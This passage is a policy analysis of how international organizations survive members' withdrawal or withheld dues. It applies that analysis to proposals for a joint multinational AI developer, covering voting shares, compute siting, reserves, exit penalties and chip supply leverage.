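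On average, only 0.7% of organizations died in a given year. Multiplying that by 5.3 gives a little under 4%, so an organization would very probably survive the year after a founder announces that it is leaving.

### Why a founder's exit looks dangerous

The founder result rests on few cases. Only about 7% of the defunct organizations, or roughly ten, had ever had a member withdraw, and not all of those members were founders. The result also stops being statistically significant when the researchers date each exit from when it took effect instead of when it was announced. They suggest that the remaining members may have adapted during the waiting period. That would fit UNESCO, which used its latest notice period to plan a smaller budget, but the result may also just be fragile.

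Even if the link is real, the exit may be a symptom of decline. The International Tin Council existed to keep tin prices up, but new technology reduced demand in the early 1980s. Two founders, the United States and Brazil, did not sign the next agreement in 1982. The council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985, and it closed in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both founders had stayed, because demand was falling and outside producers were competing with its members. Founders also left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both the exits and the dissolution.

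### What the result for powerful members means

The coefficient of −36.989 suggests that no organization in the sample died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. A Cox model typically gives a number like this when no deaths follow the event in the data, because every more negative coefficient fits slightly better than the one before and the software stops at an arbitrary point. Taken literally, the coefficient would mean that the exit cut the risk of death to less than one ten-quadrillionth of its usual level, an effect nobody could measure with a few hundred organizations. It does not measure how much the exit helped, and the high statistical significance reported with it should carry no weight.

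The simple counts are more useful. Powerful members withdrew from 51 organizations, and five of these (about 10%) eventually died, compared with 26% of all the organizations in the study. But an organization has to last long enough to lose a member, so those that die young are underrepresented among the 51. The study counts a member as powerful if its economy is among the three largest in the organization or in the top fifth, so a fairly poor country can qualify in a small regional body.

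Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's departure may help an organization by prompting reform or uniting the remaining members. In a further test, they find that organizations were less likely to die if the departing state later returned, and some sign that they were more likely to die if it did not. This is weak support for their explanation, because a state cannot rejoin an organization that has died.

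They also write that none of the 12 organizations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died, although one of them was the tin council, which did die. According to a note, the data leave out the council's final years. Including those years would not change the estimate for the year after an exit, but it would make the record of American exits slightly less reassuring.

A large contributor to a new organization would often be both a founder and an economic power. The study estimates the effect of each role separately and gets opposite results, so its results don't predict what would happen if such a member left.

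### What else affects survival

In the same models, scientific and technical organizations had about half the death risk of economic ones. That is mildly encouraging for a joint laboratory, but the category includes standard-setting and data-exchange bodies, which cost far less to run than CERN or ITER.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organizations founded since 1815. Organizations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive, and secretariat size was the only significant predictor they found. Withdrawal clauses, amendment clauses and other flexible treaty terms made no clear difference. This is some evidence that founders can include an exit clause to reassure nervous members without making the organization more likely to die.

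Debre and Dijkstra do not claim that a large staff causes an organization to survive. Powerful states may give more staff to the organizations they value most and also keep those organizations alive. If staff do help, losing money does more damage than you can tell by counting members, because it can lead to staff cuts. WHO and the UN both cut staff heavily when they ran short of American money.

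### Whether one exit leads to others

Most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that others are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. Reform can delay such departures, as it did at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The United States announced its exit in 1995 and left the next year, which cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganized, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra voluntary contributions.

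By conceding reforms, UNIDO kept Britain, a large contributor, for about 16 more years, but it did not bring the United States back. Britain withdrew in 2012, and eight other countries, including France and Denmark, had followed by 2017. They may have been copying Britain or may have shared its doubts about UNIDO.

Seeing a country struggle after leaving an organization can discourage others from following it. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, support for the union rose in other member states, whose voters could watch Britain's difficulties. The remaining governments had also refused to let Britain keep most of the benefits of membership after leaving. This supports the theory that refusing concessions can deter later threats, but EU members depend on the union far more than they do on most UN agencies.

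### What leaving costs a state

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that the damage to a departing state's reputation varies with the reputations that the state and the organization already had. It also finds that states that left economic organizations, which make up more than half of all international organizations, had limited material losses on average.

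That average comes only from states that chose to leave. Countries that would have lost heavily had a reason to stay, and some that left could get similar benefits elsewhere, so the finding does not show that any member could leave without heavy losses. It suggests that when a state does leave, the other members should not count on economic losses to bring it back soon.

### What American voters think

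Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also ran four survey experiments in the United States during Trump's first term. In one, shortly before the 2020 election, they told respondents that international organizations can be useful but sometimes fall short, and asked whether the country should stay in such imperfect organizations. 25% said it should definitely remain, 40% that it should probably remain, 26% that it should probably withdraw, and 9% that it should definitely withdraw (*Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, 2024).

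The researchers then showed people pairs of invented candidates for the 2028 presidential election. They randomly and independently varied each candidate's position on leaving international organizations and other details, such as gender, race, experience and views on the economy and education. This let them estimate how much the position on withdrawal changed a candidate's support. Candidates who favored withdrawal gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. In a second experiment, with different people, they also stated each candidate's party, because respondents might otherwise have guessed it from the policies.

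In the other two experiments, people read about a withdrawal with or without the explanation that it served US national interests. The explanation increased support for leaving, mainly among independents. Over the past century, US governments have justified more than 90% of their withdrawals and threats to withdraw on similar grounds, citing the cost of cooperation, national security or sovereignty, or the harms of globalization.

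Bargaining theory suggests that a threat to leave is harder to believe when many voters value the organization. The 65% who wanted to stay may weaken American threats less than this implies, because a president may care more about supporters than about the whole electorate, and leaders can also change their supporters' minds. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow* reports newer research from the United States and Argentina in which signals of withdrawal reduced public support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the leader's supporters.

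US administrations have not split by party the way voters have. Between 1945 and 2022, Democratic administrations announced seven of the 13 US withdrawals that went ahead. Many of these were from small bodies that few voters had heard of, such as the International Rubber Study Group. The surveys are probably better for predicting a public dispute over a famous organization than a quiet decision to leave an obscure one.

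### Where the data and the case histories disagree

The survival study counts an organization as alive even if it loses a large part of its budget. UNESCO and WHO are therefore successes by this measure, although both cut programs and staff. An organization that kept all its members by giving in to every demand would also count as a success. The death rate therefore doesn't show how independent the surviving organizations are or how often large contributors got their way.

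The case histories also give reason to doubt that a powerful member's exit leads to reform and then return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use the first US exit from UNESCO as their main example. UNESCO reformed, but the United States stayed out for a decade after the State Department judged the organization ready for an American return. The reforms may have been necessary, but they were clearly not enough to bring the United States back.

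Private threats do not appear in data taken largely from news reports. If a private threat succeeds, researchers may see neither a threat nor an exit. If it fails and the government leaves, they may record an exit without a threat. Public records could therefore make threats look less effective than they are, especially for leading states that can get what they want through informal influence.

The exit data do not include withholding, because a state that stops paying is still a member. They therefore omit the largest concession in any of the American cases, the lower UN dues agreed in 2000. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, but the data record its exit in 2017, after the organization had spent six years adjusting to the loss.

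Bargaining theory predicts that withholding dues will often work better than threatening to leave, but this prediction cannot be tested by counting exits. To test it, researchers would need to record what a government demanded when it stopped paying, what the other members conceded and when the money arrived. They would also have to separate deliberate withholding from ordinary late payment.

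## What proposals for a joint AI developer say about funding and exit

Researchers have published several designs for a joint AI developer since 2023, and seven European countries launched a small joint developer in December 2026. The designers worried much more about a member seizing the technology than about one that stops paying. Of five designs published between 2023 and 2026, none specifies what would happen to a member that did not pay its share.

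### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early and strict proposal for a joint AI developer, would give a single secure laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. The laboratory would be on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore, with its systems cut off from the internet. All members would share benefits such as medical discoveries.

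On funding, Hausenloy and colleagues say only that members would support the laboratory collectively. They give no budget shares, voting rules or withdrawal terms, and they set aside whether their plan is politically feasible. Their ban would still hurt most states that left, because members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement and to signatories that broke its rules. A state that left would presumably face the same restrictions, which would matter less to a country that already had plenty of chips.

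### "CERN for AI"

European plans usually take CERN as their model. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It estimates that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centers. The European Union, member governments and companies would pay most of this up front. The laboratory could later earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power. Its founders would be EU countries and their neighbors, including Britain and Switzerland, plus Canada.

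Petropoulos and colleagues propose a board with one representative from each country. Votes would be "partly weighted" by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, but they do not specify the weights or the threshold. They also warn that countries with a strong say over funding for particular programs might steer it toward their own industries, so their plan keeps the board out of daily management.

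They also recognize that one round of funding would not last. AI chips wear out or become obsolete after about four years, so the laboratory would need to replace them. They cite CERN as a model for longer commitments, writing that its members agree to pay for at least seven years before they may leave. (CERN's members can now leave at the end of the year after the one in which they give notice.) Under a seven-year commitment, a large contributor could leave just before the second set of chips needed replacing, since two sets would last about eight years.

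For serious misconduct, the board could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. The examples given are passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. They do not include unpaid contributions, although other members might call a refusal to pay obstruction.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that cannot afford to keep up with the United States and China on their own. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and their access to the results could depend on how much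 they gave.

That last rule would discourage withholding, because a member that cut its contribution would get less in return during the dispute. But contributed computers could be easy to take back. Abecassis and colleagues describe a way to train one model across several countries' computing centers while each country keeps full control of its own centers. They leave many choices to the founders and don't specify vote shares or exit terms.

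Governments have started much smaller. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the seven countries launched their nonprofit laboratory, EFAI, in Paris with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The difference may be the value of the computing time. Either figure is roughly 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for three years. If governments mainly supply computing time, a dissatisfied one would probably apply pressure by withholding it.

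Other official statements in 2026 concerned oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would cost far less than a developer, so its members could more easily replace a missing contribution.

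### "Intelsat for AGI"

The bridge-power plan leaves out the United States, but other proposals would put it at the center of the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allies and companies pool money for large computing clusters. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives much more detail on the terms and includes a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

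Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models elsewhere without permission. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later.

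Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries, companies and individuals joining later could buy another 23% in stages, to pay for successive training runs. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, mainly those that had not trained very large models without permission. Forethought suggests that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project paid for a run that size, 52% would be $520 billion.

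Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include the choice of company, limits on the values built into the AI, when to deploy a model, and changes to the treaty. The budget is not on the list, so the United States could apparently set it alone.

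The draft treaty protects the other founders less than the main text does. It keeps the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' separate agreement. It also doesn't say whether non-voting shares count toward the total. If they didn't count, companies bought the whole 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78%, and could make every major decision alone. Under the main text, it would still need five other founders to agree. The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but in a real treaty it would remove the main check on the largest contributor.

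### Why the author accepts an American majority

The case for 52% rests mostly on what the United States would agree to. The author expects the United States to dominate AI anyway, whether through private companies or a government project, and thinks it would join only if it kept control of most decisions. On that view, other countries should compare a minority vote with having no vote. Decisions would also be faster with a US majority.

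Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project by having real influence over a few decisions. The proposal's two main aims are to give the project a monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Neither aim requires countries such as Canada or Japan to vote on routine spending.

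The argument depends on how well the United States could do alone. The proposal lists several things the country would gain from partners, including money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The partners could also refuse to sell it chips or the machines that make them, close their markets to its AI products, or build a rival. Many of these threats seem unlikely today, the proposal concedes, but governments might behave differently if they thought AGI was close. It also recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate, to increase their bargaining power. If they could form one and carry out these threats, they might win more than 15% of the equity.

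All of that bargaining takes place before anyone signs, and countries could make the same threats afterward. The eight smaller founders would hold an average of just under 2% of the equity each, but the Netherlands could do far more damage by withholding chipmaking machines than by withholding its share of the money.

### Shareholders instead of member states

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes funding AGI development without dues. One or more ordinary companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. In one version, no country could own more than about 20%. A government would not have to ask its parliament for an annual contribution. An investor that lost interest could sell its shares, and the company would keep the money it had raised. But the company would still need new capital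 as costs rose, and a large investor could refuse to provide it.

Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to the money they put in. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of shares that carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. If the third class made up 1% of all shares and the first class made up the rest, holders of the third would have 91% of the votes. A country could therefore pay for a fifth of the company and have few of the votes.

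Bostrom worries most about the host government's power to block products, stop development, impose special taxes or seize the company. He argues that property rights would protect foreign investors better than a treaty, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, while Congress can override a treaty with a later law. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. In 1946, once the bomb worked, Congress ended that cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

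Property rights don't fully protect foreign owners either. Bostrom notes that the US government has frozen or seized foreign-owned assets during security crises. Most of the company's taxes would also go to its home country, so other governments might prefer a treaty organization that paid them their share of the profits untaxed.

### Who holds the computers and the weights

A member's power to leave depends partly on what it could keep. The most valuable assets would be the data centers and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

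Forethought's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights, split them among the founders, and require six of the nine to agree to unlock them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers once AGI exists. Each founder counts equally in the decision to unlock the weights, so six of the smaller ones could do it against American wishes. The draft treaty keeps the even split of computing power but doesn't mention the kill switches or the divided weights.

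The plan also doesn't say whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar project. To avoid this, Bostrom suggests that several countries regularly send coded messages to the data centers, and that the machines run only as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

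In an earlier version of CERN for AI, the Centre for Future Generations proposed one center for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs. Petropoulos and colleagues later suggested that countries hosting these sites might pay for their own infrastructure. This arrangement would help raise money, but a host that left would have a strong claim to keep the building and the chips.

### What happens when a member stops paying or leaves

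| Design | Who pays | Votes | Computers and weights | Nonpayment or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Members collectively, shares not stated | Not stated | One secure site on neutral ground | Not stated, but states outside face limits on chip exports |
| CERN for AI (2025) | EU, governments, companies | Partly weighted by investment | One to five computing hubs, some models licensed to companies | No rule on nonpayment, seven-year commitment suggested |
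| Bridge-power partnership (2025) | Members, in money or in kind | Not stated | A few core sites plus members' own computers | Not stated, but access could depend on contribution |
| Open global investment (2025) | Shareholders | By class of share | Company data centers, some abroad | No dues, and investors can sell |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Members, in proportion to equity | By equity, 52% for the United States | Half in the United States, weights split among founders | Not stated, but outsiders that train large models lose AI trade |

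The closest thing to an exit penalty in Forethought's draft is the loss of "good standing". A state outside the project keeps this status if it gets permission before training models above a set size and does not attack members. A state in good standing gets access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members will respect its sovereignty. A state that loses the status loses all AI-related trade with members. A country could therefore leave and still do fairly well if it did not build its own advanced AI, though it would lose its vote and its right to buy the best chips. The draft does not specify what would happen to its equity.

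These penalties would not bind the United States in the same way. Decisions about good standing and enforcement need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any action against itself while it remained a member.

Forethought's 2025 study of the original Intelsat listed enforcement among its open questions, including whether anything could hold a member to its promises once that member had a decisive lead. To address this, the 2026 plan proposes kill switches and split weights. These measures deal with seizure, but they would not stop a parliament from refusing to pay for the next training run.

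The lack of an exit clause is unusual for a plan with weighted votes, and smaller founders that expected to be outvoted would probably ask for one. The draft's terms are temporary, and members must replace them within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A dissatisfied member might wait for the renegotiation, or might start withholding funding shortly before it.

### Control by votes and control by threats

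A large contributor can control a decision because it has the votes, or because the other members fear losing its money. The United States can easily be outvoted in the UN General Assembly, so it has used its dues as leverage. With 52% of the votes in an AI project, it would seldom need to do so. The other members would have to accept the result of a vote, whereas they can refuse a threat and accept the consequences. But a majority can decide only the questions that the treaty leaves to it, while a member can attach a threat to any demand.

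"Intelsat for AGI" is the clearest example of this exchange. It would let the United States win ordinary votes, which removes most of its reasons to threaten to leave. But major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would still require other founders to agree. The United States could threaten to leave over those decisions, and the remaining investors would have to more than double their payments to replace its money.

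CERN for AI proposes a weaker version of the same trade-off. Partly weighted votes would give large contributors more influence without necessarily giving any of them control, so a country that lost an important vote could still use its money as leverage. Bostrom's model limits both voting control and financial leverage by capping each country's shares and abolishing dues, but the host government gains a third kind of power through its laws. MAGIC and the bridge-power plan do not specify voting rules, so they leave both problems to the treaty's negotiators.

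Giving a country more votes does not always stop it from threatening to leave. Germany threatened to leave CERN in 1996 even though it and Britain could together block a budget, because blocking a budget could not get Germany a smaller one. A country with a majority of the votes could vote for a smaller budget, as the United States apparently could under Forethought's draft. The other members would then lose the money even though no one had broken a rule or threatened to leave.

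## Whether a joint AI developer could withstand a large contributor's threat

In most of the disputes so far, money was the main thing a large contributor could withhold. A joint AI developer would also need chips, electricity, data center sites, specialist staff and legal permission to operate, and a few countries control most of these. A member that supplied several of them could pressure the developer even while paying its dues in full.

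### What a large contributor could withhold

A joint AI developer's budget would be far larger than those in the earlier cases. Engineers measure a data center by the electricity its computers can draw, and a one-gigawatt site costs about $44 billion to build, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of the buildings and chips spread over their useful lives. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

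A joint AI developer with enough money might still be unable to buy chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore each hold up deliveries. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including allies, and later dropped them. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so Taiwan's government, which has authority over TSMC, might have no treaty duty to the project.

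Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The largest AI data center in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The five largest planned sites are also American. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that all of Europe's major reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

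New Carlisle can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. A government could put pressure on the developer of a site like this by being slow to connect the next one, without cutting off any power. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from ordinary bureaucratic delay, just as they struggle to tell withheld dues from late ones.

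A government could also recall its staff, as the United States did at WHO, or forbid its citizens to work on the project. Forethought lists such a ban among the threats other countries could make against an American project. The remaining members could replace lost funding for salaries more easily than they could replace researchers.

Finally, the country that hosts a data center can tax it, inspect it, and decide who may use it and for what. State legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, so a project could lose a site to a state government even if the national government wanted it to succeed.

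### What each side could do alone

The leading AI developers are American-owned, so the United States could leave a joint project and still have some of the best AI in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The government does not own these computers, but the companies would keep building during a dispute, so delay would do the United States little harm. If the project had required members to ban advanced training elsewhere, the United States could lift its own ban when it left.

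The United States would still lose something. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because it is short of electricity, local opposition to data centers is growing, and many foreign customers will want computing in their own countries. But those problems develop over years, and a budget dispute might last months. The other members' strongest reply would be to stop selling chipmaking machines, which would slow the next generation of American data centers but would not affect the chips already installed.

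The remaining members would be in a much worse position. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing. China could not easily fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The members could buy access to American models, which might satisfy them in ordinary times. But foreign suppliers can restrict access in a crisis, and a government that had just left after a quarrel might attach conditions to that access.

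A European developer without the United States would face a weaker threat. If Germany left, it would probably buy AI from American companies, and the remaining members could do the same. Leaving would not make Germany a leading developer, and of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled, Germany takes longest to get a data center running. Germany could withhold its money, as it threatened to at CERN, but it would have much less else to withhold than the United States would. However, a developer without the United States would start far behind the American companies.

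### When the leaver becomes a rival

When the United States left UNESCO, it did not set up a competing World Heritage List. A country that left a joint AI developer would stop contributing to it, and might also hire away its researchers and use what they had learned to build a stronger, competing system.

Both changes increase the leaver's bargaining power. In the earlier example, an even split gave the contributor a concession of 10. If rivalry left the remaining members with 50 instead of 70 after a departure, and the leaver with 30 instead of 10, the concession would be 30.

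A notice period gave UNESCO time to plan a smaller budget, but at a joint AI developer it would give the departing member time to learn everything it could. If the other members cut off its technical access on the day it gave notice, it would probably stop paying, since it could no longer see the work it was funding.

If a member able to develop advanced AI alone left, it would also end the monopoly that Forethought wants a joint project to have. The remaining members would then have to choose between slowing down at dangerous moments and keeping up with the member that left. A large contributor could use the threat of leaving to demand less safety testing or an earlier release, and those concessions might matter more than a cut in its dues.

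The draft treaty gives the organization ownership of its models and other intellectual property, so a departing member would have no legal right to them. That would help against a company that copied a model, but it would do little about knowledge that researchers took home or a government that ignored the treaty.

### How long the money would last

Suppose a joint AI developer spends $100 billion a year, one member pays half of it, and reserves are $25 billion. The budget is about twice what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies may spend $828 billion on infrastructure that year, about eight times the developer's budget.

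If the large member stops paying, the time until the reserves run out is:

T = R ÷ (C − S − E)

Here R is the reserves, C is the missing yearly contribution, S is what the developer saves each year through cuts, and E is what the other members add each year. With no response, $25 billion in reserves covers a $50 billion yearly gap for six months. Cutting $20 billion a year reduces the gap to $30 billion, and the reserves last ten months. If the other members also raise their payments by a quarter, adding $12.5 billion a year, the reserves last about 17 months.

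| Response | Largest member pays 50% | Largest member pays 22% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | About 14 months |
| $20 billion of cuts | 10 months | 12.5 years |
| Cuts, and the others pay a quarter more | About 17 months | No limit |

If the largest share is 22%, as at the UN, the cuts alone cover all but $2 billion of the gap, and the other contributors could cover the rest by paying 2.6% more. Or they could avoid any cuts by paying 28% more.

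These times are probably optimistic, because a developer may be unable to cut $20 billion quickly. The AI company Anthropic signed computing deals worth $417 billion that run for one to 20 years, according to its stock market filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A joint developer with similar contracts would owe the money whether or not its members paid.

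A joint AI developer could save money by keeping its chips longer. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the computers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. But competitors would be buying newer chips. WHO could still do useful work after losing a quarter of its staff, whereas an AI developer that fell 17 months behind might have little to offer its remaining members.

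### If the computers stand on the contributor's soil

If all the computers were in the country that pays half the budget, its government could order the work to stop on the first day of the dispute. The $25 billion would still pay the researchers, but they would have no computers to train a model on.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 24 months from approval until its chips are running in the United States, and two to three years in most of the countries they studied. The longest of the three times for the 50% contributor is 17 months, which would end before a replacement data center opened. The $25 billion in reserves would not pay for a replacement either, because it is little more than half the cost of building one one-gigawatt site.

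Shutting down a site would also harm the host. By one estimate, a new 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month, so shutting a one-gigawatt site might waste close to $2 billion of computing every month. Other foreign customers would also wonder whether their computers were safe there. That should worry the United States, whose cloud companies sell worldwide, and it makes a shutdown less likely than a delayed permit.

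A treaty could protect the data centers from search and seizure, as host agreements usually protect an organization's offices. But if the developer hired a private company to do the work, that company would normally remain subject to local law. Shutting down the computers would not by itself give the host the models, especially if the founders had encrypted them and divided the keys.

### Capping contributions and holding reserves

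A cap on contributions makes the most difference in the budget example, but the other members have to cover the rest. If the largest share falls from 50% to 22%, the others' bill rises from $50 billion to $78 billion. If they can afford only $50 billion, the budget shrinks from $100 billion to about $64 billion.

The UN's 22% cap on any one member's share of the budget did not prevent the cash shortage of 2025, because the other members did not replace the missing American money. A large contributor would welcome a smaller bill but would be much less willing to accept a cap if its votes depended on its contribution. Under Forethought's plan, for example, the United States would lose its majority if contributions were capped at 22%.

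The developer would need more than $25 billion in reserves to outlast the 24 months it takes to build an American data center. It would need $35 billion with the cuts and extra payments in the example, and $100 billion, a full year's budget, without either. Money held in reserve can't be spent on computing. A reserve that doesn't grow with the budget also covers less over time, as happened with the UN's working capital.

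In 1999 Congress set conditions against UN borrowing and interest charges, so it would probably object to a fund plainly meant to weaken its pressure. But the United States accepted the UN's new rule on unspent money in June 2026, so it might accept a reserve whose stated purpose was to cover late payments and bad years.

### Earning money from customers

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly for handling international patent and trademark applications. Members' dues are a small part of its budget, so a government that withheld them would hardly affect its work.

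AI can earn far more than patents. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini. A joint developer with the same sales would receive about $46 billion a year, nearly as much as the missing contribution in the example, although it would spend part of that serving its customers.

This income is less secure than WIPO's. An inventor must go through WIPO to use the international patent system, but a company can change AI suppliers in days. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must still pay its computing bills. A large contributor could also forbid its own companies to buy from the joint developer. If half the customers were in that country, the developer would lose their business along with the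 country's dues.

Serving customers also takes computers away from research. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running its products. Managers who depended on sales would have a reason to release models early, which is one of the pressures a joint project is supposed to relieve. The United States would probably resist a publicly funded competitor to its own companies, unless those companies got the contracts to build the models.

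### Paying in advance and paying to leave

Members could put their money into a protected account before the developer signed its contracts. If the large member in the example paid two years ahead, it would deposit $100 billion, enough to cover its share while the others built a new data center. Threatening to stop paying would give it no leverage until the deposit ran low, and if it missed a top-up, the others would have two years' warning before the money ran out.

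The best precedent for advance payment is the capital that Intelsat's members invested in their network. WHO's investment round is a weaker precedent because it collected pledges, not cash. Borrowing the $100 billion deposit at 4% would cost governments $4 billion a year in interest. Legislatures also like to decide spending every year because that is how they control it. A large contributor might agree to deposit one year's money but would probably refuse to deposit two years' worth.

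Deposits also let a joint developer collect an exit penalty. The United States left WHO without paying, despite the 1948 condition, and no member has tested ITER's exit charge. A developer could enforce a penalty most easily by keeping something it already held, such as the departing member's deposit or shares.

Penalties for leaving may deter countries the project needs from joining. Daßler and colleagues describe how eastern European countries that were joining the European Union, and expected to be outvoted in it, successfully demanded a right to leave. Small members of an AI project would want the same protection. The founders could charge only large contributors for leaving, but the United States would have little reason to sign a treaty that singled it out. A rule that took the same fraction of any departing member's equity would be easier to defend, and the largest shareholder would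 still lose the most.

### Cutting off a member that leaves

A developer could also stop a former member from using its models. Daßler and colleagues write that a right to leave does little harm to an organization that provides "club goods", which it can deny to outsiders. It does more harm to one that provides public goods, such as CERN's published results, which outsiders can use anyway. An AI developer that ran its models on its own computers could switch off a former member's access the same day. Even a country with its own copy of the models would fall behind without regular updates.

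The threat of losing access to the models is strongest against countries that have no good alternative. The United States could turn to its own companies, so it would probably accept this rule without much argument, and the rule would do little to keep it from leaving. The loss could be serious for Canada or Japan. But if their hospitals and businesses had come to rely on the models, cutting them off would punish people who had no part in the dispute, and the remaining members might hesitate to do it.

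### Putting sites in several countries

A developer could protect itself against a shutdown by spreading its computers among several hosts and keeping some spare capacity. Suppose it needs eight gigawatts and wants to continue at full strength if it loses any one host. With two equal hosts, each would need eight gigawatts, and the spare eight would cost $68 billion a year at $8.5 billion a gigawatt. With five equal hosts, each would need two gigawatts, and the spare two would cost $17 billion a year. The developer could recover some of this cost by renting the spare computers to customers on short contracts.

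Spreading the sites across countries has drawbacks. Construction takes longer in some countries, and in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model each year of delay reduces a data center's lifetime value by about 5.5%. Training one model across distant sites is also harder than training it in one place. Adding hosts also increases the number of governments that can interrupt the work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Spare capacity removes most of that leverage as long as the hosts act separately.

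A large contributor might accept this more readily than a cap or an exit penalty. Forethought's plan already puts half the computers outside the United States, and American developers are running into electricity limits at home. But the United States would probably insist on keeping the other half. If the developer needs eight gigawatts and half its capacity is in one country, it would have to build 16 gigawatts so that it could run on the other half alone. It would then pay as much for spare capacity as with only two hosts.

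### The case that it could not resist

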